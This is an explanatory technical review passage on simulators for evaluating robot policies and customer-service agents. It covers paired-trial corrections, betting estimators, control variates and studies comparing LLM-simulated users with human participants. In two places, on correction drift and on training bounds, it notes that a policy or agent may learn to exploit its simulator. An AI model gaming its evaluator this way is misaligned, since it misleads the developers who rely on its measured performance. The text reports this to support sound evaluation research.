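3. Generate 500 imagined attempts per task, starting from real images.
4. Have a vision-language model, which answers questions about images and video, judge each attempt, and keep those to which it gives a probability of success above 80%.
5. Train the policy to imitate the successful attempts, both real and imagined.

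Ross and Bagnell's helicopter procedure used a similar loop, but with a far smaller model family. For comparison, Guo and colleagues also trained a policy only on its real successes, with the same number of real attempts. The starting policy succeeded in an average of 46.0% of attempts across the five tasks.

| Training data | Success after 250 real attempts | Success after 500 real attempts |
|---|---|---|
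| Real successes only | 64.8% | 75.2% |
| Real and imagined successes | 74.4% | 86.8% |

With 50 test runs per task, the final difference of 11.6 points is more than three standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The policy with imagined attempts did about as well after 250 real attempts as the other did after 500. The advantage was largest for drawing, at 78% against 56%. For stacking and opening a book, it was only two more successes in 50 runs, which could easily be chance.

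This is good evidence that the refined model was useful for these five tasks. We can learn little from it about the model's accuracy under new conditions, because the model was trained on recordings of the same tasks used to test the policy. Guo and colleagues tested no other tasks, and they name the small number of tasks as a limitation. The policy's success is also an indirect measure of the model's accuracy, because the policy learned only from attempts that the judge accepted and could improve even if many of the discarded videos were wrong.

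### Correcting the estimate instead of the simulator

A developer who only wants to know how often a policy succeeds does not have to repair the simulator. ASAP and learned residual dynamics corrected a simulator's steps, but a correction can also be applied to the final score alone. The developer runs a small number of real trials, each paired with a simulated trial of the same situation, and uses the pairs to measure how far the simulator is off:

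estimate = average of many simulated trials + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs

Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference. Astronomers have used it to combine a computer's classifications of many galaxies with human classifications of a few. It is valid for any simulator, however biased, as long as the pairs are a random sample of the situations that matter.

Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated trials. The developer also runs 50 pairs, with these results:

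| | Real success | Real failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated success | 34 | 7 | 41 |
| Simulated failure | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Total | 35 | 15 | 50 |

If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the real result minus the simulated one is −1 in seven pairs, +1 in one and 0 in the other 42. The average difference is −6/50, or −12 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 80% − 12% = 68%.

The variance of the differences is 8/50 − 0.12² = 0.146. Dividing by 50 pairs gives 0.0029, and the 1,000 simulated trials add 0.8 × 0.2/1,000 = 0.0002. The standard error is the square root of the sum, about 5.5 points. The 50 real trials alone would give an estimate of 70% with a standard error of 6.5 points. The developer would need about 68 real trials to reach 5.5 points without the simulator, so using it saves about 18 trials, or about a quarter of the 68.

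Even a million simulated trials would reduce the standard error only to 5.4 points, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about the gap between simulation and reality, which only real trials can measure. The correction replaces the effect of the simulator's bias on this one average with sampling noise, but it doesn't change the simulator itself, which remains just as biased.

### Why correlation matters more than bias

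The gain depends on how much the differences vary from pair to pair:

variance of (real − simulated) = variance of real + variance of simulated − 2 × covariance

The average bias does not appear in this formula. If the trials had scores instead of success or failure, a simulator that overrated every trial by exactly 20 points would be ideal, because every pair would have the same difference and the correction would remove it without adding noise.

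A simulator can also be right on average and still be useless. Suppose simulation and reality each succeed in 35 of the 50 pairs, but ten successes occur only in simulation and ten only in reality. The average correction is zero, yet the standard error rises to 9.1 points. The combined estimate is then only as precise as one from about 26 real trials, so the developer would have done better to ignore the simulator.

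The judge in Guo and colleagues' study had nearly this problem before they set the 80% threshold. It was wrong about 15 of 40 attempts, accepting eight failures and rejecting seven successes. Because these errors almost cancelled out, it accepted 23 attempts in total, close to the 22 that people accepted.

The developer can prevent this kind of harm by multiplying every simulated result by a weight λ, both in the large sample and in the pairs. The best λ is approximately the covariance between real and simulated results divided by the variance of the simulated results. If real and simulated results are uncorrelated, the best λ is zero and the estimate uses only the real trials. In the example with 41 and 35 successes, the correlation is 0.60 and the best λ is about 0.72. The estimate becomes 68.6%, with a standard error of 5.3 points, and is as precise as one from about 76 real trials alone.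 With unlimited simulation, the best λ reduces the variance by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation, which is 36% here.

Retraining a simulator can therefore make the correction more useful. In Guo and colleagues' 50 clips, the correlation between predicted and real outcomes was 0.45 for the copy trained on demonstrations and 0.80 for the copy also trained on the policy's attempts. With unlimited simulation and no weighting, 50 pairs would be equivalent to about 53 real trials with the first copy and 124 with the second. These figures are probably optimistic, because the clips replayed recorded commands. In an ordinary test, the policy reacts to the generated images, so a small early error can make the simulated attempt diverge from the real one.

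Choromanski and colleagues report correlations between simulated and real success rates, which matter for ranking policies. How much the simulator reduces the number of real trials needed depends instead on the correlation between the outcomes of individual simulated and real attempts. A simulator can rank policies well and still be poor at predicting which attempts will fail.

### How many real trials the correction saved

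Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied prediction-powered inference to a robot arm that picked up objects and put them down, in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. Their simulator was a physics engine, and they name video models as a next step. They tested a policy trained only to put a tomato on a plate, replacing the tomato with many other objects. They also tested π0, a general-purpose policy they had trained further on seven objects. Each test used 60 pairs of real and simulated trials and up to 700 or 2,100 additional simulated trials, and gave partial credit for steps such as a successful grasp.

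| Test | Real score | Simulated score in the same pairs | Correlation | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.246 | 0.188 | 0.70 | over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.825 | 0.820 | 0.59 | over 20% |
| π0, three easier starting positions | 0.983 | 0.932 | −0.05 | none |

The simulator was about equally biased in the first and third tests and almost unbiased in the second. Yet the saving was largest in the first test, where the correlation was highest. In the third, π0 nearly always succeeded, and the simulator could not predict the rare failures.

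Badithela and colleagues raised the correlation without running more real trials. They gave the policy the same random numbers in both halves of each pair, and for each real attempt they averaged 20 simulated ones from slightly different starting positions, because a single attempt can succeed or fail by luck. Their method's confidence interval is guaranteed to contain the true average at least as often as its stated confidence level, even with few trials. Another method, based on the weight λ, sometimes gave narrower intervals. But on artificial data with a known average, those intervals missed that average too often when the number of simulated trials was large.

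### When the correction fails

The formula needs pairs that are representative of the simulated trials. Suppose half of the 1,000 simulated trials involve rigid objects, for which the simulator is accurate, and half involve cloth, for which it overstates success by 24 points. A random sample of pairs would give an average correction of −12 points. But cloth takes longer to rearrange between trials, so the developer might use only rigid objects. The correction would then be close to zero, and the estimate would stay near 80%. Because the simulated and real results would match closely in these pairs, this wrong estimate would also have a smaller standard error than the one from a random sample.

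Badithela and colleagues' data show how hard this condition is to check. They had about 120 real objects and took extra simulated ones from a public collection, filtering out any unlike those in the real set. In the second test, π0 scored 0.820 in simulation on copies of the real objects and 0.772 on the extra ones. The formula gives 0.772 + (0.825 − 0.820) = 0.777, well below the real average of 0.825. The scores alone can't show whether this lower estimate is better. If the real objects are a random sample from the wider population and happened to be easy, the formula should lower the estimate. If the extra objects come from a harder population, the estimate is almost five points too low for the objects the developer cares about.

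The correction also applies only to the policy and conditions in the pairs. A new gripper pad, different lighting or a new version of the policy may change the gap between simulation and reality, especially if the new version has learned to exploit the simulator. Guo and colleagues' policy changed after every round, so a correction measured in the first round would be out of date in the second.

### Betting on the next trial

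*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) uses simulators without pairing them with real trials. It estimates performance as a weighted average of real scores, and the simulators determine the weights.

Before each real trial, a collection of simulators predicts the average score and its variance. The method bets on whether the next score will be above or below the current estimate. The bet is larger when the prediction is further from the current estimate, and smaller when the predicted variance is higher. If the simulators predict 0.65 with a variance of 0.1 and the current estimate is 0.60, the bet is 0.05/0.1 = 0.5. That trial counts half as much in the final average as one with the maximum bet of 1. After each trial, the method gives more influence to the simulators that predicted the score well.

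Mahboob and colleagues prove that the weighted average has a smaller expected squared error than the plain average only if

reduction in variance > (bias caused by the weights)²

The weights cause bias if they tend to be larger for trials with high scores, or for trials with low ones. They also don't always reduce variance. If all trials are equally variable, equal weights already give the smallest variance, so the bets can reduce it further only if they contain information that the plain average lacks. The ideal bet uses the true average, which the developer is trying to estimate and simulators can only approximate.

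As a warning sign, the method tracks an imaginary fortune that grows with correct bets. If the bets have no advantage, the fortune has at most a 5% chance of ending at 20 times its starting value. Strong growth is therefore evidence that the simulators are informative, though Mahboob and colleagues stress that the amount of growth isn't the probability that the weighted average is more accurate.

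The method was tested on a robot arm that moved a small bucket 102 millimetres, measuring how far from the target the bucket landed. The "simulators" were collections of made-up probability distributions, built without any information about the robot. Most collections gave smaller errors than the plain average after the same number of real trials, particularly in later trials. A deliberately one-sided collection of 17 distributions did not help. The evidence is weaker than the 90 test sequences suggest, because they were overlapping runs of 30 trials taken from only 119. At most three such runs could be taken without overlap.

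Mahboob and colleagues compared errors after equal numbers of real trials, so their results can't be read as a percentage of trials saved. They also compared their method with their reconstruction of Badithela and colleagues' method on a simulated walking robot. With 30 pairs and 20 additional simulated trials, the paired correction did worse than the plain average. With 3,200 additional trials, it beat the plain average and roughly matched betting. This change follows from the formula. In the 50-pair example, using 20 simulated trials instead of 1,000 would raise the standard error from 5.5 to 10.4 points.

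### The same correction during training

*Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (Hemo, Sefi and colleagues, 2026) applies the paired correction to training. A control variate is a quantity correlated with the one of interest, whose average is known or easy to compute. In the 50-pair example, the control variate was the simulated outcome.

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms learn to predict the long-run value of each action and adjust the prediction after every step. A common way to use a simulator is to mix its steps with the real ones, but then its bias enters every adjustment. Hemo and colleagues combine them differently:

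adjustment = average of (real − λ × simulated) over real steps + λ × average over many simulated steps

For each real step, they put the simulator into the same state, take the same action, and compute the adjustment the simulated result would have caused. This is easy in MuJoCo, where an engineer can set every joint's position and speed. It would be harder in a video model that starts from a photograph, which doesn't show speeds.

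They prove that the resulting adjustment is correct on average, however biased the simulator is, and that with the best λ it never varies more than an adjustment from real steps alone. As in evaluation, the benefit grows with correlation. But the simulator can reduce only the variation that comes from which states and actions happen to be in the real data, not the variation that comes from randomness in what the real robot does next. With a correlation of 0.6, the first kind would shrink by at most 36%, and the total by less.

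The proof assumes that the developer knows how often the policy reaches each state and action in reality relative to the simulator. The method needs these ratios because the policy visits different situations in the two, and errors in the ratios can reintroduce the bias. Hemo and colleagues report that their method matched or outperformed training on real data alone. They tested it on standard MuJoCo benchmarks, where another simulation stands in for reality, so how much real data the method would save on a physical robot is still unknown.

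## Language models that play customers: simulated users against real people

An AI agent that handles returns or flight changes has to deal with people, but testing every conversation with paid participants is slow and expensive, so developers often have a second language model play the customer. This simulated user is a simulator in the same sense as the straight-line model of the heater. The state is the conversation so far, the action is the agent's next message, and the simulated user predicts the customer's reply.

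### How τ-bench works

In 2024 Shunyu Yao and colleagues published τ-bench (tau-bench), which became a standard test of customer-service agents. It has 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. A task runs as follows:

1. The simulated user receives a written instruction with the customer's goal. In one task, the customer wants to swap a desk lamp for the cheapest one available, get any price difference on a gift card and know the total refund.
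2. The agent receives a policy document, such as the rules for returns, and tools for looking up and changing records in a database. It does not see the instruction.
3. The two exchange messages until the simulated user ends the conversation.
4. A program checks that the final database matches the single correct result and that the agent's messages contained the required information. The agent passes only if both are right.

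The simulated user controls how soon the agent learns each fact and what happens after a mistake, but not whether the customer gives up. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that the instruction fixes the customer's willingness in advance. *UserProxyBench* (2026) found that the simulated user also broke its own rules in nearly a quarter of the runs counted as successes for the agent.

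### 451 people and 31 simulators

To measure the gap between simulated and real users, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people in the United States play the customer (*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*). Three separate groups covered all 165 tasks. Everyone dealt with the same agent, GPT-5.2, and 31 language models then played the customer in the same tasks.

Zhou and colleagues summarise the comparison in the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100 and averages six parts:

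- communication style, such as politeness and the length of messages
- information pattern, meaning how much detail the customer gives and how early
- clarification, such as questions, doubts and pushback
- reaction to errors, such as frustration or a change of strategy
- ratings, meaning how closely the simulated user's survey answers match people's
- outcomes, meaning whether the agent succeeds as often as it does with people on tasks of similar difficulty

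Each of the first four parts averages several measured habits. If a habit appears at rate *M* in the simulator and *H* in people, its score is

100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages contained a polite phrase, compared with 15.3% of people's, for a score of 48. Only 1.0% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, for a score of 7.

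| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction | Ratings | Outcomes | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, compared with other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 91.9 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 88.1 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 72.1 | 82.8 | 73.5 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 67.4 | 86.0 | 62.0 |
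| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 91.9 | 60.3 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 simulators. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked near the bottom, yet it reproduced the agent's success rates as closely as one group of people reproduced another's. For a developer who only needs success rates, the outcomes column is a better guide than the index.

The simulators were generally more cooperative than people and said more at the start. In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. The person typed a name and postcode, got an error, tried again and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o wrote full sentences, explained that it didn't remember the order number and finished in three turns. When the agent made a mistake, people sometimes just repeated that the agent had the wrong reservation, while simulators tended to suggest another approach. The measure of reactions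 is rough because it counts words such as "unacceptable" or "instead" anywhere in the conversation, whether or not the agent had just made an error.

With people, the agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations. Most of the general-purpose simulators gave a higher rate, up to 77.8%.

Simulated users also gave more generous ratings. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did on a three-point scale, and reported greater willingness to use the agent again. But it judged task completion slightly more strictly.

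Simulated users show similar habits when they want a plan instead of a refund. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,124 conversations by 146 people with 1,856 simulated ones about travel, recipes, gifts and learning a skill. People usually worked step by step. Simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at the start, except when choosing gifts. The two sets differed in their number of tasks and mix of assistants, which may explain part of the difference.

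### Too easy on some tasks, too hard on others

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) show in *Lost in Simulation* that developers can't correct for simulated customers by subtracting a fixed amount from the agent's success rate, because these customers don't always make the agent's job easier by the same amount. They ran the retail tasks five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They then chose 18 tasks, three at each success rate (0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%), so the agent's average success with the simulated customer was 50% by construction.

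People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then played the customer with the same agent, each in four of the tasks. With the US participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, less than five points below the simulated result, but the errors at some levels were much larger. Seshadri and colleagues calculated a calibration error by averaging the absolute gaps between simulated and real success at each level, weighted by the number of human conversations. It was 15.1 points.

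On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with the simulated customer, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time, so the simulator was about 31 points too hard. On tasks where it had succeeded with the simulated customer 60% of the time, it succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time, so the simulator was about 21 points too easy. If the six levels of simulated success count equally, the published averages imply that the simulator was also about 10 points too easy, on average, at the other four.

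Multiplying every simulated result by 0.904 would correct the overall average but leave the hardest tasks at 0% and lower the 60% result only to 54%, still 15 points too high. Subtracting 4.8 points everywhere would give the hardest tasks a negative success rate. The direction of the error also depends on the mix of tasks. A benchmark split equally between tasks with 0% and 60% simulated success would understate real success by about 5 points (30% against 34.9%), while one with only the 60% tasks would overstate it by 21. The paired-trial correction used for robot policies would need new pairs for each mix.

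Part of the 15.1 points probably comes from how Seshadri and colleagues selected the tasks. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task fails five times in a row about a third of the time. Some of the "0%" tasks would therefore have gone better in a fresh set of runs, even with the same simulated customer. The selection affects all the groups of participants in the same way, so it is a less likely explanation for the differences between them:

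| Participants | Agent's success with people | Simulated minus real success | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, all | 45.2% | +4.8 | 15.1 |
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | −0.6 | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | +10.6 | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | +3.8 | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | +6.5 | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | +6.3 | 17.6 |

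For speakers of Standard American English, the simulator was almost exactly right on average but off by 11.7 points at a typical level. For speakers of African American Vernacular English, it was too easy even on average. Like the heater's straight line, which could not fit all three readings, a simulator that gives one success rate for everybody cannot match both groups. It must miss at least one of them by 5.6 points or more, half the difference between their success rates.

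The difference between the two US groups remained after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. But they recruited White speakers of one dialect and Black speakers of the other, so the study can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups. The differences between countries were too small to rule out chance.

Conversations with simulated customers also fail for different reasons than conversations with real people. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with humans. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated failures and 24.5% of the human ones, while the customer alone was at fault in 40.0% of the simulated failures and 62.2% of the human ones. A developer who studied only simulated failures would work on the agent's own mistakes and learn less about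 how to help a confused customer.

The agent's success rate also depends on which model plays the customer. On the full set of 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The difference between the two Claude models is about three standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance. Seshadri and colleagues can't tell whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 is better at the role or saw the benchmark during training.

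### Stronger models and better prompts

These problems do not consistently lessen as language models improve. Within the GPT series, the User-Sim Index rose from 62.1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. But it fell from 74.7 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 61.7 for the much more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 66.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 59.2 for Claude Opus 4.

Later models have not closed the gap. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 82.4% to 84.4% of conversations when GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash played the customer, compared with 63.6% when the customers were people. Zhou and colleagues measured the same 63.6% with GPT-5.2 as the agent. If *MIMESIS* reused their measurement, some of the 20-point gap comes from a better agent rather than easier customers.

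Developers can also tell the model to behave less like an assistant. Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5 mini on 50 tasks, prompting it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors.

| | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages with a dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
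| Messages expressing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Calibration error (points) | – | 18 | 29 |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The prompt reduced politeness, but it made the simulator too uncertain and less emotional. The index fell, and the success rates moved further from those measured with real people. Zhou and colleagues call this a small initial experiment that doesn't rule out better prompts.

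When Seshadri and colleagues told GPT-4o to use polite phrases only once or twice per conversation, the calibration error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and by 6.2 for Indian participants, but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer a typical name and a city from one of the three other countries lowered the error for India by 7.9 points but raised it for Kenya by 8.6.

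These changes are hard to interpret because Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks into difficulty levels again after each change. With the politeness prompt, 11 of the 18 tasks changed level, but much of this could be chance, because each task was run only five times. A task with a true success rate of 50% would change level about three times in four if someone repeated the five runs with the old prompt.

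Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, present a system that learns from about 170,000 conversations how human users differ from simulated ones and from each other. It prompts an ordinary language model with instructions based on these differences and examples from similar human conversations. Kantharuban and Mueller report that the system reproduced the agent's success rates and types of failure better than other persona-based methods when tested against 483 of Zhou and colleagues' human conversations. They also found that human-like dialogue doesn't guarantee human-like outcomes, which fits the result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

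Many developers try to make simulated users seem human. In *PersonaForge* (2026), people judged 72% of simulated conversations to be human, against 75% of real ones. With 16 conversations of each kind, the test could have missed a sizeable difference. Even a perfect score would not show how often an agent succeeds with simulated users.

### Models trained to be users

Another remedy is to train a model specifically to imitate people. Zhou and colleagues tested four small models specialised for user simulation or human-like behaviour. CoSER-8B scored 67.2 on the index, UserLM-8B 62.0, HumanLike-7B 59.8 and HumanLM-opinion 46.9, all well below the best general models. UserLM-8B sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent instead of playing the customer. It also included nearly twice as many order numbers and other identifiers in each message as people did.

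The agent succeeded less often with all four models than with people. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes earlier work in which user models trained on real conversations also lowered an assistant's apparent performance, and takes this as a sign that they exposed hidden weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues say the agent did worse with their four models because the models were bad at following complicated instructions. An agent can't book the right flight for a customer who gives the wrong date, so a low success rate is no better evidence of realism than a high one.

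Newer specialised models do better. Phan and colleagues trained MIMESIS, which has 4-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions, in three stages. The model first learned to predict what users say next in real conversations. It then learned from conversations in which people also wrote down why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train it on a range of simulation tasks, including one for 13 realistic behaviours such as gradually changing the requirements or not answering a question properly.

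Phan and colleagues report that the larger version scored higher than current general models on Zhou and colleagues' index. With every purpose-built simulator in their comparison, the agent's success rate was within 10.3 points of its rate with people, while with every off-the-shelf model it was off by at least 14.9. An error of 10 points is still large for a developer deciding whether an agent is ready for customers.

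### Training an agent with an aligned simulator

When developers use a simulated user for training, its errors can change what the agent learns. An agent may propose a bad edit to a document, for example, and a simulated user may accept it where a person would object. The agent then receives a reward for the bad edit. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, calculate how much such errors can matter over a conversation of *H* turns, numbered from 0:

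|*J*real(π) − *J*sim(π)| ≤ *R* × (*H*δ₀ + (*H* − 1)δ₁ + … + δ*H*₋₁)

- *J*real(π) and *J*sim(π) are the expected total rewards of agent π with real and simulated users.
- *R* is the largest reward possible in one turn.
- δᵢ is the difference between the simulated and the real user's possible replies at turn *i*. It is 0 if every reply is equally likely in both and 2 if the two never give the same reply.

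Early errors count most because they change the rest of the conversation. If δ is the same at every turn, the sum is δ × *H*(*H* + 1)/2, which grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. With δ at 0.02 and *R* at 1, the limit is 0.56 for seven turns and 2.1 for fourteen.

In Wang, Yuan and colleagues' experiments, the agent receives a reward only at the end of the conversation. The same proof then gives a smaller limit, *R* × (δ₀ + δ₁ + … + δ*H*₋₁), which is 0.14 for seven turns and 0.28 for fourteen. This limit grows in proportion to the conversation's length, not its square. Both limits apply to one fixed agent, and δ can grow during training as the agent learns to exploit the simulator.

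To reduce δ, the team trained a simulator based on Qwen2.5-7B to reproduce the user's side of recorded conversations, then froze it. They used this aligned simulator to train a small agent, Gemma 3 4B, on two tasks. The first was helping a user edit a document, scored by BLEU, which measures how closely the wording matches a reference text. The second was helping a student with mathematics, scored by whether the final answer was right. The table gives averages over three runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

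| Training of the agent | Editing (BLEU) | Mathematics (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 (1.5) | 82.3% (0.6) |
| Fixed recorded conversations | 33.8 (1.8) | 85.0% (0.0) |
| Practice with a prompted simulator | 26.1 (1.2) | 89.3% (3.4) |
| Practice with the aligned simulator | 34.6 (1.0) | 91.5% (1.3) |

Practice with the prompted simulator made the agent clearly worse at editing than no training, and aligning the simulator removed this harm. In mathematics, the aligned simulator's advantage over the prompted one is about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The same is true of its small lead over fixed recordings in editing.

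These results provide little evidence about people. The paper describes aligning the simulator with human behaviour, but its appendix states that the recorded "users" were another language model, Qwen3-235B. The same model played the user in the final tests and judged the mathematics answers. The aligned simulator had therefore learned to imitate the model that later tested the agent. The experiment shows that training helps an agent more when the simulated user it trains with resembles the one it is tested with.

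Phan and colleagues avoid part of this problem. They trained agents in eight environments with either MIMESIS or GPT-5.5 as the user, then tested them with nine simulated users not used in training. The agents trained with MIMESIS did better with all nine. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) likewise reports that simulators trained on logs of real users produced better assistants than prompted simulators. But nine language models may share behaviors that people don't have, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than a test with people. Phan and colleagues mention a study by Suh and colleagues that included a test with 283 people.

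### Objections to the human comparisons

The people in the two τ-bench studies were playing customers, and *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* objects that earlier work compared simulators with role-players like these. Real customers know what they bought, care about the refund and can give up or phone instead. A paid participant reads the goal from a sheet and may misread it, which could account for some of the 62.2% of failures that Seshadri and colleagues attributed to the customer. The human baseline is therefore also a simulation, and its bias could raise or lower the agent's success.

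Zhou and colleagues also kept only the conversations that a GPT-5 judge accepted as good role-play. In a check of 51 conversations, the judge rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. If it tended to reject conversations with clumsy or impatient customers, those that remained were tidier than the full set, so the true gap is larger than the reported one.

Logs of real customers involve no acting, but they record only what each person said to the original agent. A simulated replay has to preserve the customer's needs while responding to a new agent that may act differently. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), which draws on 442,516 real sessions and 20,100 simulated replays, therefore checks whether each replay keeps the original goals, constraints and persona, and whether simulated users as a group resemble real ones.

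Some of τ-bench's tasks are known to be faulty. Since people and simulators did the same tasks, this can't easily explain the whole gap between them, but it makes the exact percentages unreliable. The automatic check also often disagreed with the participants, who considered 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failed to be successful, and 33% of those it marked as passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The benchmark's score rose from 63.6% to 77.8%, but the share of satisfied customers might have changed by a different amount.

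The models are also old. Seshadri and colleagues' agent was GPT-4o, released in May 2024. Zhou and colleagues repeated their test for five simulators with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent and got almost the same ranking, but they did not collect new human conversations with that agent. Phan and colleagues' results make it unlikely that newer general models have solved the problem, though the doubt about their human figure leaves the size of the remaining gap uncertain.

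### Assistant training, prompts or missing human data

A language model can write a blunt three-word message when asked, so the model family is much less restrictive than the straight-line model of the heater. The bias must come mainly from how developers train and prompt the model, and it remains once they freeze both.

Phan and colleagues blame assistant training, which rewards a model for being helpful and explicit. This is consistent with the simulated users' politeness and full first messages. They also report that the agent succeeded about 15 points less often with two small Qwen models, which they describe as pretrained, than with people, and more often with the three commercial models than with people. But these models also differ in size, maker and ability to follow instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of assistant training.

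The effect of prompts is easier to isolate because an experimenter can change the prompt and keep the model. Zhou and colleagues' test shows that the prompt affects how a simulated customer talks. Its effect on the agent's success is less certain, because their test used only 50 tasks and Seshadri and colleagues' used 18. Neither study shows how much of the gap the best possible prompt would close.

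The best evidence that missing human data contributes to the bias is that MIMESIS came closer to people than the Qwen models it was built on. But its training combined human conversations, written reasons and rewards for selected behaviours, so the improvement can't be attributed to the human conversations alone. Kantharuban and Mueller's system improved the match without retraining the model that plays the customer, which suggests that an assistant-trained model can act more like a person when it has better information about people. However, that system changed the instructions and added examples at the same time, so their effects can't be separated. A cleaner test would be to take one model before and after assistant training, train copies of each version on real customer conversations, give all of them the same prompt, and compare the agent's success with these simulated customers to its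 success with real customers on the same tasks.
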